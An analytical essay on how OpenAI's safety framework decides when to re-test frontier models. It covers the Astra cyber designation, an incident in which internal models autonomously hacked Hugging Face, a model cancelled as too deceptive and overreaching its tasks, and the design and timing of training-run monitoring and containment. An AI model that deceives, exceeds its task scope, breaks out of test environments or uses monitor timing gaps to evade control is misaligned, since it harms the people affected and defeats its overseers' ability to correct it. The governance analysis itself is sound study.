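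The blogger Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, proposes independent auditors for all internal deployments and mandatory logs for untested models. The logs suit this case better because they would be required whether or not anyone had classed the model as deployed.

### Astra, before release

OpenAI intended to release Astra, so version 2 of the framework would have required tests before deployment in any case. But the results mattered well before then, because a model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development.

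On 7 August 2026, after internal evaluations, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stresses that this was a preliminary assessment, not a classification. OpenAI said it was following the approach it took in 2025, when its models began to show advanced biology capabilities. As with ChatGPT agent, it acted before confirming the capability and continued testing. It also said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model before deployment.

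The final designation came 25 days later, on 1 September. By then OpenAI had published three statements about a model it had not yet released, whereas the public had waited until 87 days after launch for GPT-4o's results. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company declined to say exactly when a broadly available version would arrive. OpenAI also warned that the model's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

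OpenAI hasn't said which clause led it to test Astra when it did, or how many earlier checkpoints it had tested. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company caught the model as it approached the threshold or some time after the model had crossed it, though either would be consistent with version 2.

The timing also makes the policy look slightly better than it should in Astra's case. OpenAI had discovered less than three weeks earlier that its own models were behind a serious break-in. Any company would then have examined its next model's hacking skills closely, whatever its policy said about plausible chances.

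### "Halt" or "slow down"?

Under version 2, OpenAI was to "halt further development" of a model at Critical, but it halted only some work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes slower development and a pause in activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, but that some training and evaluations met the new requirements and could run.

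This may have been compatible with the text. On 7 August, Astra was only possibly Critical, and the duty to halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards. OpenAI had begun to introduce stricter controls during Astra's development, so it could say that it had specified them in time. But outsiders could not compare those controls with a Critical standard, because OpenAI had not published one. If OpenAI writes the standard while the model is in training, it has a strong incentive to write one that it can meet.

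OpenAI had expected to avoid this by updating the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It announced the revision eleven days after raising the possibility of a Critical designation for Astra, then made the designation under the old text. OpenAI hadn't promised to update the framework first, but the purpose of doing so was to decide what Critical required before a valuable model depended on the answer.

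The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team that July and described the change as streamlining ahead of a possible stock-market listing. OpenAI still ran the tests that led to Astra's designation, so the work evidently continued. It is less clear who is now responsible for noticing that a test is due.

### Faults in the rules and faults in their use

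A rule is at fault if OpenAI can follow it exactly and still leave a dangerous model untested or unprotected. Two such faults are the lack of a minimum testing time and the practice of choosing safeguards only after a test.

OpenAI most clearly failed to apply a rule with o1, which it had both a duty and a specific reason to test after training. Its response to the warning signs in May 2026 was a more serious failure, though mostly one of security and communication. Late publication was neither kind of failure, because neither version of the framework sets a deadline for publishing.

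No published case shows a dangerous model going untested because OpenAI had removed the compute rule. This is weak evidence in the company's favour, since an untested model would have no results to publish.

| Model | What changed | Trigger that applied | What OpenAI tested, and when | What it published | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | New model; voice came later | Beta: capability change | An earlier version, then the launch model in one week | Card after 87 days | Rule: no minimum time |
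| o1 (December 2024) | Post-training after the main tests | Beta: capability change, test after training | Near-final checkpoint | Card at launch | Application: no retest of hacking |
| Deep research (February 2025) | More training, web browsing | Beta: capability change | The system, before launch, according to OpenAI | Card after 23 days | Neither; late publication |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | New model, weaker than the best | Beta: arguably capability change | Not public | No card | Unclear |
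| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | More training, new tools | Version 2: new frontier system | The system, before launch | Card at launch | None evident |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Public weights | Version 2: new release, with fine-tuned tests | Ordinary and maliciously fine-tuned versions, before release | Card and research paper | Rule: no margin for later methods |
| Internal Model 1 (July 2026) | New internal research model | Version 2: development clause, if OpenAI forecast severe risk | Evaluation under way during the incident | Incident reports, no Preparedness level | Both: safeguards came after tests, and staff missed early signs |
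| Astra (August 2026) | New model in development | Version 2: planned release, probably also the development clause | Version in development, by 7 August | Three statements before release | Rule: no Critical standard ready |

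## Triggers based on dates, training stages and capability levels

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework ties testing mainly to deployments. Since May 2026, OpenAI has taken on other duties that apply on certain dates, at certain stages of training, or once a model reaches a certain capability level. Most require a document or a safeguard rather than a new capability evaluation, and only the reporting duties are required by law.

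| What sets it off | What it requires | Is there a law behind it? |
|---|---|---|
| Six months pass | A decision on whether to update a report | Yes, the EU's AI Act, through a voluntary code |
| An old reason for accepting a risk no longer holds | A new risk assessment and, if appropriate, an updated report | Yes, as above |
| OpenAI deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model | A public report | Yes, in California |
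| A frontier reinforcement learning run | A written safety argument | No |
| A model moves to internal or external deployment | A safety review of the model and its safeguards | No |
| A model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Monitoring of training and tests that involve tools | No |
| A model reaches an agreed capability limit (proposed) | Proof of sufficient safeguards | No |

### The six-month decision

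Under its Frontier Governance Framework, the document for its legal duties in California and the EU, OpenAI records its risk assessment and safeguards for each covered model in a Model Report. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of these cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
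- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under an appendix to the EU code, which roughly means that its risks are no greater than those of a model OpenAI has already assessed.

The exception for unchanged capabilities is reliable only if OpenAI knows whether they have changed. If nobody has tested the model since the last update, a better scaffold could have made it more capable without anyone noticing.

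The exception for upcoming releases matters more the faster OpenAI releases models. Suppose a decision is due on 10 June and a stronger model is due on 1 July. OpenAI can skip the update in June. By December, the older model may no longer be among its most capable, in which case the six-month check no longer applies to it, even if millions of people still use it. The exception also depends on a planned release, which OpenAI may cancel. In September, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was too deceptive and exceeded the scope of its tasks, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The Frontier Governance Framework doesn't specify what happens to a skipped update if the stronger model is never released.

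### When an old justification fails

If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its basis for accepting a model's risks, it must also carry out a systemic risk assessment, regardless of the date, and then update the Model Report as appropriate. Its examples of such triggers are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

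This test would be easy to apply if OpenAI recorded its original reasons well. The framework helps by having OpenAI document, when it accepts a model's risks, the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification may no longer hold. For example, OpenAI might write that a model is acceptable because it can't work unattended for more than an hour. If an update lets the model work unattended for six hours, staff can see that the condition has failed without arguing about whether the improvement is "significant". OpenAI doesn't promise to publish these conditions.

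The framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, far below version 2's threshold for severe harm. It also brings back something close to the persuasion category, now called "harmful manipulation". But OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with many of these risks, so the category may not lead to new tests before release.

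The biggest gap is in the coverage of internal models. The framework applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers internal models only "in some cases," for risks that come from a model circumventing oversight, and OpenAI doesn't say which cases.

### Lighter tests and the EU's list

OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations to find out whether a model needs more safeguards or an updated report. It says it might do so when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed.

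The EU code calls for lighter tests at suitable points throughout a model's life, which companies could define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computation a model uses to answer), or what the model's tools and surroundings let it do. These options would allow a rule triggered by a twofold increase in compute, like the beta's, or one based on inference compute, which could catch gains from longer thinking that a measure of training compute misses. OpenAI's two examples include neither kind of rule.

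One gap in version 2 is that it requires automated tests only after someone has decided that a deployment is covered. A quick test at each update would close that gap, but the word "may" makes such a test optional.

### California's rule on modified models

California's law requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI's framework never uses the phrase "substantially modified". Its closest equivalent is a list of events that could undermine a Model Report, but the list applies only to models subject to the EU's AI Act. Readers therefore can't tell whether six weeks of post-training, for example, would lead to a new report in California.

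The law also has a calendar trigger. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The rule covers models that the public may never see, but it doesn't require the developer to make a new assessment.

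These laws use compute mainly to decide which models they cover. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. Both thresholds are fixed totals of physical compute. If a developer continued training a model from 3 × 10^26 to 7 × 10^26 operations, the beta would have required a test because compute had more than doubled, but the model would already have been above both legal thresholds before the increase.

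The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. California law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, including for failing to follow their own published frameworks. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under that law. Breaking a commitment in the Frontier Governance Framework could therefore lead to a fine, which gives OpenAI a reason to be careful about where it writes "will" and where "may".

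### A safety case for each major training run

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case, an idea from safety-critical industries, as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 apply the idea earlier, during the reinforcement learning of frontier models, when models practise long tasks with tools and can do damage if they escape.

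The three parts of the guidelines are alignment training, containment and monitoring. A simple safety case might consist of three claims, each needing its own evidence: that a model is unlikely to try to leave its test environment, that it would fail if it tried, and that staff would notice the attempt in time to stop it. For containment, OpenAI recommends letting checkpoints from frontier training runs attack the test environments so that engineers can find and close gaps.

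A safety case would be hard to defend without testing the model's capabilities. A test in which an early checkpoint fails to break out shows that the environment can hold that checkpoint. If the model becomes much better at hacking halfway through the training run, that result no longer supports the safety case, and the developer needs to repeat the test with a newer checkpoint. A well-written safety case could therefore bring back some of the testing during training that the beta required and version 2 mostly dropped.

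One recommendation goes further and makes a test result a condition for continuing. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set specific thresholds that block further progress. If a model behaved well only when it noticed a test, much of the other evidence would be worthless.

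According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, several senior managers would review the document, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them could veto the run. This is stricter than version 2, under which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only makes recommendations. The managers in charge of a run would also be accountable for its safety case, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically, whether or not a manager thought the alert was serious.

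The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. Mowshowitz was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough even if OpenAI followed them fully, but thought that following them would put the company "miles ahead of where we are today".

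### A review before each new stage

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases. The document divides a model's life into three stages: research, in which OpenAI trains and tests the model in closed environments; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, in which it becomes available to people outside the company. OpenAI says it requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage.

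This moves some reviews much earlier, because a model must pass review before employees start using it, whether or not version 2 covers that use. The post does not explain whether an updated version of a model that employees already use must be reviewed again. If updates don't need another review, a model could improve gradually within a stage without triggering one.

A model that never leaves research doesn't meet it either. The internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was still in testing, so a review before internal deployment would have come too late. For research models, protection has to come from safety cases and the environment. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system.

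The reviews involve evaluation, though not always of capability. OpenAI says it evaluates both models and safeguards at each stage, and in research it does so to gain confidence in a model's alignment, meaning what the model tends to do rather than what it could do. It then judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, which also requires some measure of capability. SAG review is optional here, since OpenAI says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group.

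Some outsiders will see part of this work. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for assessments that complement its safety cases. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to documents from its safety cases. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. They might therefore never find out if the company let a model advance without a review.

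### Monitoring from GPT-5.6 Sol upwards

In August 2026, OpenAI began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After it decided on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Before these changes, OpenAI had concentrated on monitoring what it considered its riskiest work, such as internal deployments of frontier models, and had not monitored all training and inference with tools.

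The monitoring system first uses classifiers to inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. If they detect something worrying, they pass it to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the system first detects the problem, or longer if staff are slow to act. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers.

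Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives the monitoring the same scope, and the company's account doesn't mention an exception for small experiments. The rule requires a safeguard, not an evaluation, but to apply it OpenAI has to know roughly how capable a model is. Making that estimate is easier than deciding whether a model has reached High or Critical, because staff only have to compare it with a model they know well. They can also start monitoring before the formal tests, which fixes part of the problem OpenAI had in July, when it was testing a model before choosing suitable protections.

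OpenAI hasn't published how it compares models with Sol. If it uses a general measure, a small model trained only for hacking could rank below Sol overall and still be better at breaking into computers. OpenAI's strictest security rules would still protect that model because they cover all cyber-related work, but it is unclear from the text whether the monitoring rule would apply to it.

The distinction between internal and external deployment may soon matter less, because OpenAI said in its November post that it monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

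### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's latest proposal is a capability trigger for the whole industry. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* also gives the company's own, previously private scores.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates the probability of each possible next token. Suppose a text contains three tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. To find the perplexity, take the average logarithm of these probabilities, reverse its sign and undo the logarithm:

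exp(−(ln 1/2 + ln 1/4 + ln 1/8) / 3) = 4

On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. The log-perplexity is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

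The table converts some of Pachocki's figures, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The third column is the probability a model would have to assign to each correct token to get the same score.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Equivalent probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
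| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | A later model: answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Future models: further major abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate the models in the last row, and how to stress-test their safety cases, by the time anyone first uses those models. This would be a re-assessment trigger in the old sense, since a number would determine when new tests were due. He also proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

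OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes, and say developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They consider perplexity, used with other evaluations, the most promising basis for these thresholds. They think the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor a model. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called this a "high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

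### Is it better than effective compute?

Using perplexity removes the need to estimate the efficiency factor, which is the most uncertain step in calculating effective compute. The developer measures how well the trained model predicts, and a more efficient run gets a lower perplexity.

A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, thought perplexity was a much better measure than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right one. Mowshowitz quotes this view in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and welcomes the published figures, but objects that perplexity covers only pre-training and so misses "at least half the picture".

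OpenAI's figures support his objection. On Mowshowitz's reading of the graph, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and most of the progress between them came from post-training and reasoning. A trigger based only on perplexity would have missed most of that progress. Effective compute could in principle include it, if someone estimated the gain from post-training.

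Pachocki acknowledges this limitation, writing that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. A strict limit on perplexity could encourage developers to keep a base model just short of the limit and spend more on post-training, where the measure can't detect the improvement. The "other measurements" in the proposal would have to detect that improvement, but OpenAI hasn't specified them.

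He also warns that developers would struggle to compare their scores, because they use different test sets and training data. Microsoft's AI chief also objects that scores from different companies aren't directly comparable, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code. Outsiders can't verify them, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Greek outlet Infocom.

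The way a model divides words into tokens can change its average loss per token, even on the same text. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses are 0.90 and about 1.13, so the second looks much worse. Developers could avoid this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but they would still have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training.

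Pachocki also cautions that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. He admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. A developer could therefore use a perplexity trigger to decide when to look for new dangers, but not what to look for, and would still need tests for hacking, biology and any other dangerous abilities that might emerge.

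Finally, nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, though it must be above zero because some text is unpredictable. Suppose the minimum on OpenAI's test set is 0.60. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, from 0.99 to 0.91, would then have removed about a fifth of the avoidable loss (0.08 of 0.39). An equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of what remained (0.08 of 0.16). Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger jumps in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so equally spaced limits would become less and less cautious.

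Pachocki's proposal doesn't bind any developer yet, and it sets no first limit or date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Neither his post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions another developer agreeing to the plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a shared standards body for early 2027, which would be a natural place to negotiate such a limit.

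### Where the rewrite stands

OpenAI said in August that the revised Preparedness Framework would combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. The eWeek article *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* said another version was being prepared.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has since published the revision. In late September, the company was still working on "a framework to codify" its training guidelines, which may or may not be the Preparedness Framework. The posts by Pachocki and by Altman and Brockman in November don't mention a new version, so Version 2 seems to be the latest published one. OpenAI hasn't said whether the revision will include the stage reviews, the monitoring rule or a perplexity limit.
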